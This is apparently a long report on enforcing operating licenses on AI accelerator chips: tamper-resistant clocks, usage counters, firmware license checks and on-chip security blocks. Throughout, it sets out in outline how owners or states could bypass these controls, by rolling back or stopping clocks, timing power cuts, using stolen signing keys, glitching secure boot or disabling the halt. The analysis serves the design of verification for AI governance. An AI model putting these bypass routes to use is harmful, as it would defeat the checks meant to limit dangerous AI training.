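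Redmond Channel Partner's *VMwares Updates Cause Problems CEO Apologizes* (2008) quotes VMware's chief executive, Paul Maritz, as explaining that the update's code caused the product license to expire when a server's clock reached midnight on August 12. Customers who had installed the update could no longer start virtual machines or move them between servers. The log file contained a message that the product had expired, with advice to check the machine's date and time.

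The problem arose because the servers' clocks were correct. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) offered customers who had already installed the update a workaround, which was to set the server's date to before August 12. AusCERT's *VMware ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 patch causing error* (2008) records that a Canadian government advisory repeated this advice. eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008) included instructions to turn off automatic network time and set the date back to August 10, and reported that this solved the problem at once. VMware's page also included a customer's request for a patch that would open the "licensing backdoor". VMware replied that its code had no backdoor, though setting the date back had much the same effect.

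VMware warned in 2008 that setting back the clock had serious side effects, because databases, mail servers and other programs on the same machines also relied on the date. Setting back a clock inside an AI chip would not cause these problems if the chip used that clock only to check licenses, so the owner would not have this reason to avoid it.

The failure also shows that it matters when a system checks the date. According to eWeek's first report, virtual machines that were already on kept running. A later eWeek story, *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update*, said that they shut down at midnight, but VMware's own notice mentions only failures to start and to move, which fits the first account better. If a chip checked the date only at start-up, its owner could similarly keep computing past the deadline by never switching it off. Petrie says that a chip with a usage meter has to compare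 the reading with the allowance frequently, and he suggests tying this comparison to an operation that happens often and is hard to disable.

A well-defended clock can make it harder to recover from a license issuer's honest mistake. Every server with the faulty update failed when its clock reached the same date, starting in Asia, where midnight came first. VMware aimed to have an emergency patch ready by six that evening, California time. Until then, customers could get their systems running again only by setting the clock back, which a well-defended clock would have prevented.

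### Clocks that only move forward

The obvious defense against setting a clock back is to use one that only moves forward. Many computers already have such a clock in their Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that stores keys and signs reports. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry standard, sets the rules for this clock. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists March 2026 as the date of the standard's newest version.

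In the 2019 version, a TPM keeps two measures of time, called Time and Clock. Time counts the milliseconds since the TPM's circuit was last powered on, so a power cut resets it to zero. Clock is meant to follow the real date. Software can move Clock forward but not back, and the TPM periodically saves its value to permanent memory so that it doesn't restart from zero after a power cut.

The one exception is that Clock returns to zero when the computer gets a new owner. According to the standard, this is harmless when the change of owner also destroys the keys that depended on Clock, but nothing that survives the change should rely on Clock. An operating license for a chip's identity number would survive it. Because the license restricts the owner, an AI chip would need a stricter rule than a laptop.

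A clock that never goes back also has a drawback. If a fault or an attacker moves it ten years ahead, every license will appear expired, and nobody can set the clock back. According to the standard, anyone with the right authorization could set Clock arbitrarily far into the future. An attacker who wants to disable a rival's data center might find this more attractive than free computing time.

### Stopping the clock

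An owner who can't turn a clock back may still be able to stop it. A clock that keeps the date while the chip is off needs its own power supply, usually a small battery. Without one, it stops or loses the date.

Makers of streaming devices have already met this problem. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (Nagare, Sabbineni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the device stores a signed record of what its user has paid for. The record is valid for 24 hours, and the device can check it without waiting for a server. On devices without a battery-backed clock, the supposedly secure clock occasionally reset to a factory date after a complete loss of power, which could make an expired record look valid again.

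Their remedy was to save a "Last Known Good Time" in protected storage whenever the device contacted the server. If the clock showed an earlier time at start-up, the device had to fetch the time from the network before it accepted anything. They also ran 1,000 automated attacks, some that replayed old records and some that shifted the clock. They report that the system caught every replay, but give no separate figure for the clock attacks.

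However, a saved time is only a lower limit on the current time. The chip can use it to detect a clock that has jumped back to the factory date, but not one that stopped on June 1 and resumed from June 1 a month later. A license with two days left when the chip went into the warehouse would still have two days left when the chip came out.

The TPM has this weakness. Its Clock normally stops while the machine is off, and under the standard, software is supposed to move it forward after start-up. But a cheating owner has no reason to let it. So a license whose expiry date was checked against the TPM's Clock would not run out while the machine sat switched off in a warehouse.

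According to the standard, an attacker who controls the machine can never bring back something that has already expired, but can effectively stop time for things that haven't expired yet. This is possible even if the machine is sometimes switched on, because the TPM may wait up to 2^22 milliseconds, or about 70 minutes, between saves of Clock. After a sudden power cut, Clock resumes from the last saved value, so the time since that save isn't counted. The TPM marks its time as unsafe until the next save, and also counts its restarts. The standard therefore suggests limiting restarts as well as time, for example by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots.

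The safest rule is to treat an AI chip that has lost track of time as unlicensed until it gets the time from a source it can verify. This covers ordinary power cuts and also battery removal, an attack that would be practical on a large scale. If it took five minutes per board, five technicians could remove the batteries from 10,000 boards in about a month, with no laboratory and hardly any skill. But the rule would also stop an honest operator's chips when their batteries wore out.

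### Slowing the clock

A clock keeps time with an oscillator, a circuit or crystal that vibrates at a steady rate, though its surroundings affect that rate somewhat. An attacker might try to change those surroundings, so O'Gara and colleagues propose a clock that continuously corrects itself for temperature and pressure. If its sensors detected abnormal conditions, the chip could take drastic action, such as deleting the private keys it uses for licensing or identification.

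Slowing the clock can extend a license only by a limited amount, unlike stopping it. The TPM standard requires Clock to run within 15 percent of the true rate and lets software adjust the rate by a similar amount. If the clock ran 15 percent slow, a date thirty days away would take about 35 days to arrive. In the worst case, according to the standard, someone with the right authorization could make the clock wrong by almost a third, which would stretch the thirty days beyond forty. An issuer could compensate by setting earlier dates.

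Comparing several clocks should make it harder to slow them without detection, but only if the clocks are independent. Chips often derive many internal clocks from a single oscillator. Slowing that oscillator would slow them all, so comparing them would not reveal the change. The chip needs at least two clocks that respond differently to changes in temperature and voltage.

### Faking or delaying the time from outside

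A chip could also get a signed date from a server. As with licenses, the chip has to include a nonce in its request so that the owner can't replay an old reply. Even then, the owner can delay the reply. If the server signs "June 1" and the owner delivers the reply on June 20, the chip sets its calendar nineteen days behind.

The chip can limit the error in the date by timing the reply. If it accepts only replies that arrive within ten minutes, the date can't be wrong by much more than ten minutes, even if the chip's oscillator runs 15 percent slow. A rough timer is therefore enough, and the chip doesn't need to have kept the date beforehand.

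Satellites also broadcast the time. O'Gara and colleagues consider using satellite signals to verify where chips are, and the problems with that also apply to verifying the date. GPS signals can be faked. Authenticated signals, such as those from a service on Europe's Galileo system, may be harder to fake, but an attacker might still record a genuine signal and play it back later. O'Gara and colleagues note that defending against replays may require a secure clock near the chip, which is a problem if the chip relies on satellites because it has no secure clock. The owner would also have to install antennas.

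An air-gapped site would have to send the nonce out and bring the signed date back by courier, so it could not meet a ten-minute limit. With a two-day limit, the chip's calendar could be up to two days behind. If a site is already exchanging nonces with a server to learn the date, the issuer might as well answer the nonce with a license, and then the chip would need no calendar.

### Counters that survive a power cut

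A chip that keeps its allowance through a power cut needs a monotonic counter to record how much it has used, because an owner who could erase that record could use the same allowance again.

A chip's fast memory loses its contents without power, while memory that keeps its contents, such as flash, is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues see flash as a likely choice for storing the count. But a chip can't write to flash anywhere near 1.7 billion times a second, so it has to keep the running count in fast memory and copy it to flash now and then. A power cut can erase anything it has counted since the last copy.

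| Interval between copies | Writes to flash over five years of running | Usage that one power cut could erase |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 158 million | One second |
| One minute | 2.6 million | One minute |
| One hour | 44,000 | One hour |
| One day | 1,800 | One day |

A flash cell typically tolerates between a few thousand and about 100,000 rewrites. Hourly copies might therefore be manageable, especially if the chip spreads them over several cells, but copies every second would not be. The TPM standard allows its 70-minute gap for the same reason.

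If the chip copies its count once an hour, an owner who cuts the power just before a copy gets almost an hour of uncounted use. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to plan for power cuts that an adversary has timed. They suggest combining routine copies at regular intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor, a component that stores a little electricity. When the chip detects that the power is failing, the capacitor keeps it running just long enough to copy the final count. An attacker who could remove or drain the capacitor could again get up to an hour of uncounted use from each power cut.

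The other remedy is to round up. At every start, the chip adds a fixed amount to the saved count, as if it had used the whole interval before the power failed. If the chip saves the count every hour, an owner gains nothing by cutting the power and may lose up to an hour. This needs no extra hardware, and it seems clearly the better default for a usage meter. Rounding up works badly for a calendar, and the TPM standard rejects it for Clock, because each power cut would push the date further into the future and nobody could move it back.

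One-way fuses don't wear out and can't be erased, but a chip has only enough of them to count license activations. Petrie's 2024 design therefore keeps no permanent record of how much of a license remains. He explains that preserving the remainder through a power cut would require permanent memory that the chip can rewrite but outsiders can't. Without that memory, a power cut at a random moment wipes out half a license on average, or 3.4 days in the 10^15-cycle example.

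The security block that Petrie proposed in 2025 as an alternative to random nonces counts its licenses in antifuses, which need a high voltage to write. Several blocks would probably share one circuit that generates this voltage, and Petrie concedes in a footnote that an attacker might be able to disable it. If the count then stopped rising, the block would produce the same nonce again and accept an old license. As with a stored license, the block would have to confirm that the new count had been recorded before adding to its allowance.

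A chip could do without permanent memory if it never lost power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this for a related purpose, keeping signed records of a chip's work for an inspector to collect later. The chip could hold these records in ordinary memory if the inspector could verify that the power had stayed on. The chip's system software could securely log the time since start-up, or the inspector could send the chip a password at start-up, to be held in the same memory and returned on request. A chip that had lost power in between would no longer have the password.

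This would detect a power cut but not prevent one. It suits a working data center better than a shipment, unless someone keeps the chips powered in transit.

### Designs that need no trusted clock

In both of Petrie's designs, the chip counts cycles or operations, so it doesn't need to know the date. Only the issuer needs to track the date, since it signs a new license each week or stops signing. The owner can't tamper with the issuer's clock.

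A chip can also enforce a time limit by measuring only the time since start-up. In another proposal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chips would periodically send out records of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation arrived within an expected time. A simple timer can measure that interval while the chip is on.

Designs with broader aims do need a clock. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a separate processor that would monitor an AI chip and check compliance with many kinds of rules, including rules about time. Accurate timekeeping is the third of their 25 design requirements. The licenses with dates that Scher and Thiergart and *Resourced Authority* describe also need accurate timekeeping.

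Without a date, a chip can't determine whether the issuer signed a license yesterday or two years ago. This hardly matters for a challenge-based license, because the chip loses its nonce and its allowance when it loses power. It does matter for a stored license. If 10,000 chips were shipped, each with one unused license for 10^15 cycles, the shipment would carry enough allowance for 2.4 × 10^24 operations, whether it sat in a warehouse for six weeks or six years.

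A date would let that allowance expire, but only if the clock were reliable, so it makes sense to keep the cycle budget even in a license that has a date. If the owner stopped the clock, each license would still end after 10^15 cycles, and the damage would be limited to the licenses the issuer had already signed.

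## Enforcing licenses in firmware, and how firmware is bypassed

An owner who can replace the program that reads a chip's counter and clock can run the chip without a license, even if the counter is sound and the clock is accurate. In Petrie's 2024 design, that program is firmware.

The reason to use firmware is speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building governance hardware into the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. A firmware update could reach those older chips in the meantime, but it can't add physical protection they lack.

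### From power-on to halt

The chip runs secure boot, then checks its license, and halts when its allowance runs out. Anyone who gets altered firmware past secure boot can omit the license check and the halt.

Petrie concludes that a chip needs three security features to make licensing hard to evade, and that all three are relatively common. Firmware verification blocks firmware that the manufacturer never signed, and rollback protection blocks firmware that it signed but has since replaced. The third feature is memory that the owner can't rewrite, which stores the minimum version number and the record of used licenses.

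His evidence that existing chips have these features is NVIDIA's March 2024 product brief for a version of the H100. According to the brief, a component called the CEC authenticates the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU boot, and also supports rollback protection and key revocation. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, adds that NVIDIA fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture and that the chip can attest to its state. None of this shows how well the boot check would resist tampering by the chip's owner. Scher and Thiergart accept that the H100 appears to have rollback protection but think it is probably not secure enough for a treaty. The brief also covers only one product from 2024, so it is weak evidence about later generations.

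In April 2024, Petrie estimated that development would take three to six months and that, in the best case, licensing could reach new and already sold chips within a year. No manufacturer announced such firmware during that year. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still said only that it may be possible, and a year later Ansari had found no working prototype of on-chip enforcement. Scher and Thiergart had estimated one to three years, even assuming political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Petrie could still be right about the engineering time, since no manufacturer is publicly known to have tried.

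### Getting owners to install it

Outsiders can't write this firmware without the manufacturer's help, because accelerator designs are mostly secret and the manufacturer has to sign the firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components on an accelerator, so the help needn't come from the main chip designer. But a networking component, for example, could presumably only cut a chip off from other chips. That would disrupt a large training run, but the chip could still work alone.

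The manufacturer might agree if licensing allowed it to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out. Owners of existing chips have less to gain, because the update only adds restrictions. Petrie suggests compelling them by law where possible. Elsewhere, the US government could make the update a condition of favorable treatment in future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives should work on large cloud companies, which buy chips every year, but would have little effect on smugglers, who have no warranty and don't seek government approval.

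### What an unlicensed chip can still do

O'Gara and colleagues describe secure boot as an extreme form of throttling, because a chip with inauthentic firmware doesn't start. A chip without a license needs a milder restriction, because some program has to be running to accept a new license.

Petrie's chip halts when its license runs out, even in the middle of a job. In a large training run, thousands of chips need each other's results to continue, so one expired license could hold up all of them. Training programs regularly save their progress, which limits how much work is lost.

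If chips dropped to 1 percent of normal performance, as in RAND's version, the owner could still save work and run tests, so an administrative mistake would do less harm. But 1 percent of a large fleet's performance can be a lot of computing. Ten thousand H100s at 1 percent speed would need about eight years to complete the 10^25 operations they could normally finish in a month, while a million H100s at that speed would finish in a month.

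The slowdown could also be less than 100-fold. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak spends much of its time waiting for data. If the throttle slowed the arithmetic but not the memory or the links between chips, the chip would hardly have to wait and might reach nearly all of its reduced peak. It would then be only 40 times slower, and the eight years would shrink to a little over three. Scher and Thiergart suggest that measures against states should make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A throttle to 1 percent would make it take at most 100 times as long, so a treaty would need a lower limit or a complete halt.

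O'Gara and colleagues also mention throttling only one function, such as memory transfers. An unlicensed chip could then keep doing less worrying kinds of work, but owners would have a reason to rewrite their programs to depend less on that function.

### Intel On Demand

Ansari notes that RAND compared its design to Intel On Demand. Intel sold some fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors with certain functions switched off, and customers could pay to switch them on. Intel offered a one-time activation, during manufacturing or after purchase, and a pay-per-use version through hardware providers such as HPE and Lenovo.

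Box, an Intel engineer, explains in his notes on the Linux driver for activation that the customer first loads a certificate into permanent memory inside the processor. The customer then loads a token, which the processor authenticates using that certificate and applies to its own configuration to turn on the new function.

An AI chip could accept an operating license much as Intel's On Demand processors read a signed license in silicon. But On Demand is a poor precedent for stopping a chip when its license expires, because Intel's one-time activation never ran out and a processor whose owner bought nothing still worked as an ordinary processor.

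Intel also appears to have abandoned it. According to TechSpot, Intel archived the project's code on November 10, 2025, and plans no further support. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* explains that customers objected to paying extra for circuits already inside processors they had bought. Owners of AI chips would have more reason to object, because they could lose the whole chip rather than just optional features.

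### Old firmware and flawed firmware

If a chip gets licensing only after its sale, all of its earlier firmware is genuine and contains no licensing, a problem that a new chip doesn't have. For example, if licensing arrives in version 7, an owner who could go back to version 6 would have a chip that passed secure boot and ran without a license.

Rollback protection prevents this, but only after someone has raised the chip's stored minimum to 7. Petrie would ask owners to raise it when they first install the update, and then to prove through attestation that they did. If the chip's signed report doesn't already include the minimum version, the manufacturer would have to add it. This is easier for new chips, because the manufacturer can raise the minimum before selling them.

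Nobody can lower the minimum firmware version once it has been raised. An operator who finds that version 7 crashes therefore can't return to version 6, so cautious operators would probably ask for a trial period first. During the trial, they could remove the licensing at any time by reinstalling older firmware. Each increase also uses up some one-way memory, which Petrie hoped to use for recording licenses.

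Rollback protection doesn't help if the newest version has a flaw. Suppose version 9 lets owners skip the license check. The manufacturer can fix the flaw in version 10 and tell everyone to raise their minimum version to 10, but an owner who ignores the instruction can keep version 9 and, Petrie warns, could exploit the flaw indefinitely. The chance that at least one version has such a flaw also grows with every release. If a manufacturer released four versions a year for five years, and each had a 5 percent chance of containing one, that chance would reach 64 percent.

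Petrie recommends testing each version thoroughly and paying researchers who find flaws and disclose them privately. He also wants outside experts to try to break the design, because the manufacturer may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about security. Governments could give manufacturers a further incentive by relaxing export controls on chips in which nobody found serious flaws. These measures should help, but bounties mainly attract people who wouldn't gain more by using a flaw than by reporting it. A government that expected to leave an agreement could keep a flaw it had found secret for years.

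Expiring licenses give the issuer some leverage to make owners update their firmware. Scher and Thiergart suggest that firmware restrictions are especially hard to make robust if they aren't tied to expiring licenses, which would force frequent updates. For example, the issuer could refuse to renew a license until the chip's report showed firmware version 10 or later. The owner would then have to either update before the current license expired or exploit the firmware flaw and stop requesting licenses. Stopping the requests would alert the issuer, but the chip would keep running. A chip can't receive the update while it is in a shipping crate.

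### Anyone who can sign for the manufacturer

A thief with the manufacturer's firmware key could bypass licensing without finding a flaw. The thief could sign firmware that has no licensing and give it a high version number, so that it passed both secure boot and rollback protection. An employee could do similar damage without stealing the key, by hiding a backdoor in an official release or creating a modified version for someone else.

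Petrie lists both dangers and says the manufacturer must keep the key secure, but doesn't specify how. A common precaution is to store signing keys in dedicated hardware and require several people to approve each signature. This makes theft harder and limits what one dishonest employee can do, but helps less against a backdoor that the approvers don't notice.

NVIDIA's brief also mentions key revocation, which makes a chip stop accepting a compromised key. The manufacturer first has to learn that the key was stolen, and a careful thief might use it only on machines that nobody inspects. The revocation also has to be installed on the chip, which a cheating owner will avoid doing. Revocation therefore protects honest owners from forged firmware much better than it protects the license issuer from cheating owners.

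Under a treaty, the manufacturer's own government might also bypass licensing. China might worry that the United States would order NVIDIA to sign firmware that doesn't enforce licenses, for use in American data centers. Chinese inspectors would find no broken seals, and the signature would be genuine. They could ask to examine the firmware, but Petrie and Aarne expect firmware to be harder to verify on a proprietary chip than on a processor designed for auditing. The treaty could also require a second signature from China on every version, but chips already sold presumably check only for the manufacturer's signature at boot, and an update might not be able to change that.

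### Attacks on the boot check and the halt

Attackers who have the chip can also interfere with the hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot disturbs the chip while it checks the signature, so that unauthorized firmware passes. Only some chips have protection against this.

Even well-funded manufacturers find such protection difficult. Intel designed SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs inside a processor, to withstand attackers who controlled the rest of the machine. SGX has had repeated vulnerabilities, some of which involved disturbing the hardware, and Ansari cites them as a reason for caution about protected computing in general.

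This attack is less convenient than exploiting a software flaw. Secure boot runs at every start, so the attack has to succeed on every chip each time it restarts, unless the attacker leaves equipment attached to the board, where inspectors might find it. Petrie hopes that such attacks will be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, which seems reasonable if the attackers are thieves but is much less reassuring if the attacker is a state. At $1,000 per chip, for example, attacking 10,000 chips would cost $10 million, and Scher and Thiergart assume that states may spend billions of dollars to get around verification.

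An attacker who defeats the boot check might also be able to mislead the license issuer. If the altered firmware could use the chip's device key, it could sign a false report that the chip was running the latest official version. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to keep the key out of the firmware's reach. If the chip was not designed that way, a firmware update may not be able to add this protection.

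An attacker might instead leave the firmware alone and, if the design allows it, run programs that never trigger the check that compares the meter with the allowance. Petrie's remedy is to tie the check to a frequent operation, but this requires finding an operation that every useful program needs. If the chip's design is secret, probably only the manufacturer can find one.

The last step an attacker can target is the halt itself. If they disable it, the chip will keep computing with an allowance of zero, even though every earlier check worked. Petrie says only that the defenses will depend on how the manufacturer implements the halt, and O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on how people could circumvent throttling on current chips. The halt may be the least developed part of the design. If the firmware stops the chip by sending a signal to another component, the attacker only has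 to block that signal, just as the owner of a distant chip could block a remote "off" command. A chip whose circuits needed regular permission to continue would be safer, but building one generally means designing new circuits.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict what owners could do with its chips. In early 2021, graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Mining involved making an enormous number of guesses, and the hash rate is the number of guesses per second. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that NVIDIA would limit the hash rate of its new RTX 3060, which went on sale on February 25. NVIDIA later called this feature Lite Hash Rate.

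The limiter worked partly through the driver, a program on the owner's computer that controls the card. According to a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060*, the driver would detect specific features of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. NVIDIA had told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing", because it required a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*.

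NVIDIA caused the limiter to fail within three weeks of the card's launch. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that a driver released to developers and Windows testers contained internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because it carried NVIDIA's genuine signature. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but too many people already had copies, and it had no expiration date. The driver had no Linux version, which large mining operations would have preferred, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

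NVIDIA then introduced new versions of the limiter on later cards, and NiceHash, a mining software company, gradually overcame them. NiceHash achieved a partial bypass in August 2021 and later a complete one (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*), which Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* dates to early May 2022. It mostly defeated the third version that same month (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*, 2022).

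| Version of the limiter | Introduced | What removed it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (RTX 3060) | February 2021 | NVIDIA's own signed driver, in March 2021 | Less than three weeks on Windows |
| Second (most of the range) | Summer 2021 | NiceHash software: 70 percent of full speed in August 2021, 100 percent in May 2022 | A few months in part, almost a year in full |
| Third (two cards) | 2022 | NiceHash software: 90 percent of full speed on May 19, 2022 | Less than five months |

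NiceHash didn't explain how its complete bypass worked. This was presumably to make it harder for NVIDIA to fix, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggests. But its tool for the third version of the limiter required a recent NVIDIA driver, which suggests that NiceHash had found a way to avoid triggering the limiter without replacing NVIDIA's code.

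If so, that part of the story is weak evidence about operating licenses. The limiter had to distinguish mining from gaming on a programmable chip, and miners could keep changing their software until it no longer looked like mining. A license meter counts clock cycles the same way for every program, so the owner gains nothing by disguising one. Petrie therefore expected licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter. The license check would also run on the chip, whereas the limiter relied partly on software in the owner's computer.

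A mistake like NVIDIA's driver release, however, could defeat firmware licensing, and older chips would be more vulnerable than the RTX 3060. Smith told a reader that every earlier RTX 3060 driver had the limiter, so miners had no unrestricted version to go back to until NVIDIA released one by mistake. H100 owners, by contrast, already have genuine firmware without licensing.

The limiter's history also shows that some attackers need little motivation. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about five dollars a day, which was apparently enough to make the bypass worth developing. Once NiceHash had the bypass, any miner with a suitable card could download it and defeat the limiter without technical skill.

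### How well firmware would hold against each opponent

Firmware licensing would probably work fairly well in a minimally adversarial setting, such as against a data-center company that wants to avoid paperwork. Such a company is unlikely to risk its expensive accelerators in a physical attack. The main danger is a ready-made bypass that its staff could download, as miners did. But if the company then stopped sending the reports required for new licenses, the issuer would have good reason to inspect it.

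The covertly adversarial setting is harder. Scher and Thiergart consider firmware licensing on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", but think it may be effective when combined with security cameras or other ways of revealing tampering. Ansari likewise argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, and need not make it impossible. Cameras would help against attacks that require someone to open a server or attach equipment, but they can't show which firmware a chip is running. A government with a stolen key or knowledge of a secret flaw could switch to unlicensed firmware without anyone touching the machines.

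The issuer could try to detect that by demanding signed reports from the chips at unpredictable times, provided the attacker couldn't forge them. A treaty that relied on firmware would therefore need both physical monitoring and trustworthy attestation. Moving chips out of the building would end most of the physical monitoring, and chips that were switched off would send no reports.

An openly adversarial state that has kept the chips no longer needs to hide its attempts to bypass the licenses. It can spend months experimenting on a few chips, destroying some, while the rest run on any remaining licenses. The manufacturer can't fix flaws on chips whose owner refuses updates. Firmware licensing might delay such a state until it finds a bypass that works on thousands of chips, but nobody has measured how long that would take, and a flaw discovered in advance could nearly eliminate the delay.

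Petrie proposed firmware as a first step for this reason. He expected chips with better hardware protection to take two to four years, and he designed the licenses to work on both kinds of chip. An issuer could therefore start with firmware and keep the same approval process when the better-protected chips arrived.

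## Building the license check into the chip's circuits

Firmware licensing depends on a single program, so one successful attack on that program lets the whole chip run without a license. Petrie's 2025 design moves the license check into thousands of security blocks, which are small circuits spread across the chip. Each block controls some part of the chip's ordinary work. The firmware only carries messages to and from the blocks, so an owner who replaced it would still need licenses.

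### What a security block does

Each block has its own random number generator for nonces, signature checker for licenses, and usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A block with no allowance left stops doing a job the chip needs to function.

Petrie's simplest example of such a job is directing packets of data. The block sends a packet left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. Once the allowance runs out, data no longer reaches the circuits that need it. Other blocks could handle part of the chip's addition. To avoid slowing the chip, designers could choose jobs where signals have time to spare, but they would have to make sure that an owner couldn't do without those jobs.

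The random number generator can be tiny. Petrie cites a design with about 70 transistors, based on a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping at slightly unpredictable moments. The issuer's public key is stored in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are set by the pattern printed on the chip during manufacturing, so nobody can change the key afterwards.

### Half a percent of the chip

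The signature checker accounts for nearly all of a block's size. Petrie relies on a published circuit with fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 per block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share for 10,000 blocks is:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

This estimate is a share of the chip's transistors, which he treats as a share of its area. The blocks could take up more area than that, because they need wiring and because transistors are usually packed less tightly in logic than in memory. But even at three times the estimate, they would take up only 1.5 percent of the chip. A signature checker this small is probably slow, but that hardly matters if it handles one or two licenses a day.

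Engineering effort may be the bigger burden. Petrie concedes that the leading accelerator designers would have to do considerable work, that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate use. The task is familiar, though, because chip designers routinely add ready-made circuits from other companies.

### Why the odds favor the defender

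Petrie argues that security blocks reverse the attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one weak point, because the attacker has to defeat block after block without damaging the ordinary logic beside them.

Suppose an attacker edits the circuits with a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and add connections on a finished chip, and that 99 percent of the edits work without breaking anything. The chance of getting through 1,000 blocks is:

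0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about one in 23,000

An attacker with a 99.9 percent chance of editing each block successfully would succeed on all of 1,000 blocks in more than a third of attempts, but on all of 10,000 blocks in only about one attempt in 22,000.

Petrie also wants to make each edit harder. Designers could place the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that a slip would ruin that logic, and could duplicate the allowance counter so that one edit wouldn't be enough. He notes that the smallest features of AI chips are already too fine for most common ion-beam machines. This advantage may shrink, since O'Gara and colleagues observe that the machines are getting cheaper and that the methods manufacturers need to analyze their own faulty chips also help attackers.

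The attacker's effort multiplies with each block only if a failed attack ruins the chip. A laser pulse or brief voltage disturbance that fails to fool a block may leave the chip undamaged, so the attacker can try again, and the effort then grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. At one minute per block, a chip with 10,000 blocks would take about a week, and 10,000 such chips would take about 190 years of machine time. A state could buy 200 machines and finish in about a year, although a power cut would erase any allowance gained this way.

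Security also depends on how many blocks an attacker has to defeat. Petrie says every block in one passage and a majority in another, reasoning that a fault anywhere would spoil the whole computation. That seems too strong, because manufacturers routinely sell large chips with a few faulty cores switched off, and the rest of the chip works normally. If each block guarded a single core, an attacker who defeated a third of the blocks might get a third of the chip's performance. The blocks therefore have to guard parts that every core needs, such as the paths that carry data between cores.

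### Attacks that reach every block at once

The odds above hold only if the blocks fail independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that one flaw opens all of them, adding more blocks won't reduce that chance.

The most obvious weakness the circuits share is their design, because a mistake in it would appear in all 10,000 copies and nobody can correct a circuit after the chip leaves the factory. To reduce this risk, Petrie proposes using several physical layouts and several kinds of block on the same chip. O'Gara and colleagues add that accelerators stay in use for only about three years, so a manufacturer could limit the damage by fixing the flaw in its next generation. That helps somewhat with export controls, but three years is a long time for a flaw to remain in use under a treaty meant to stop a training run.

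The blocks may also share the issuer's public key, so a thief with the private key could license all of them. Petrie's countermeasures include storing the private key in secure hardware, requiring several parties to sign each license, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Mask ROM makes separate keys harder to provide, because chips printed from the same pattern have the same key and the manufacturer would have to alter part of the pattern for each batch. Nobody can rewrite the public key on a finished chip, so the issuer couldn't lock out a thief by switching to a new key.

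All the blocks also share a power supply, so one voltage disturbance could affect thousands of them at once. Petrie proposes that the blocks make their critical checks at random times, so that no single disturbance hits them all during a check. He also proposes adding detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense an attack.

Finally, an owner might get around the blocks by writing programs that use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that every path for computing or moving data passes through several blocks. The auditors should also look for leftover test circuits, which engineers use to read and set values inside a chip, because an owner who could reach one might be able to set the allowances directly. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) requires that a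 related design have no exploitable debugging logic.

An audit of the plans can't rule out a backdoor that someone adds at the factory. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If the backdoor is in the printing pattern, every chip has it, so even a small sample would include it. Recognizing it is harder, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes get more difficult to find as chips grow more complex.

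These countermeasures are untested. Petrie does not report making a chip, and his size estimate combines circuit figures that other engineers published separately. Nobody has measured how long it takes to defeat one block or tested whether a second is easier to defeat.

### Blocks that do without randomness or cryptography

Petrie describes three variants of the block, each of which leaves out something that might fail. A chip could contain all of them, so that an attacker who broke the main signature method would still have to defeat the other kinds of block, provided each kind controlled something essential.

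| What the variant leaves out | Failure it guards against | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Random number generator | Nonces that an attacker can predict or influence | One-way memory that counts licenses |
| Public-key cryptography | A broken signature method, for example by a quantum computer | A secret key in every block |
| All cryptography | A flaw in any cryptographic method or circuit | A long secret that the issuer also knows |

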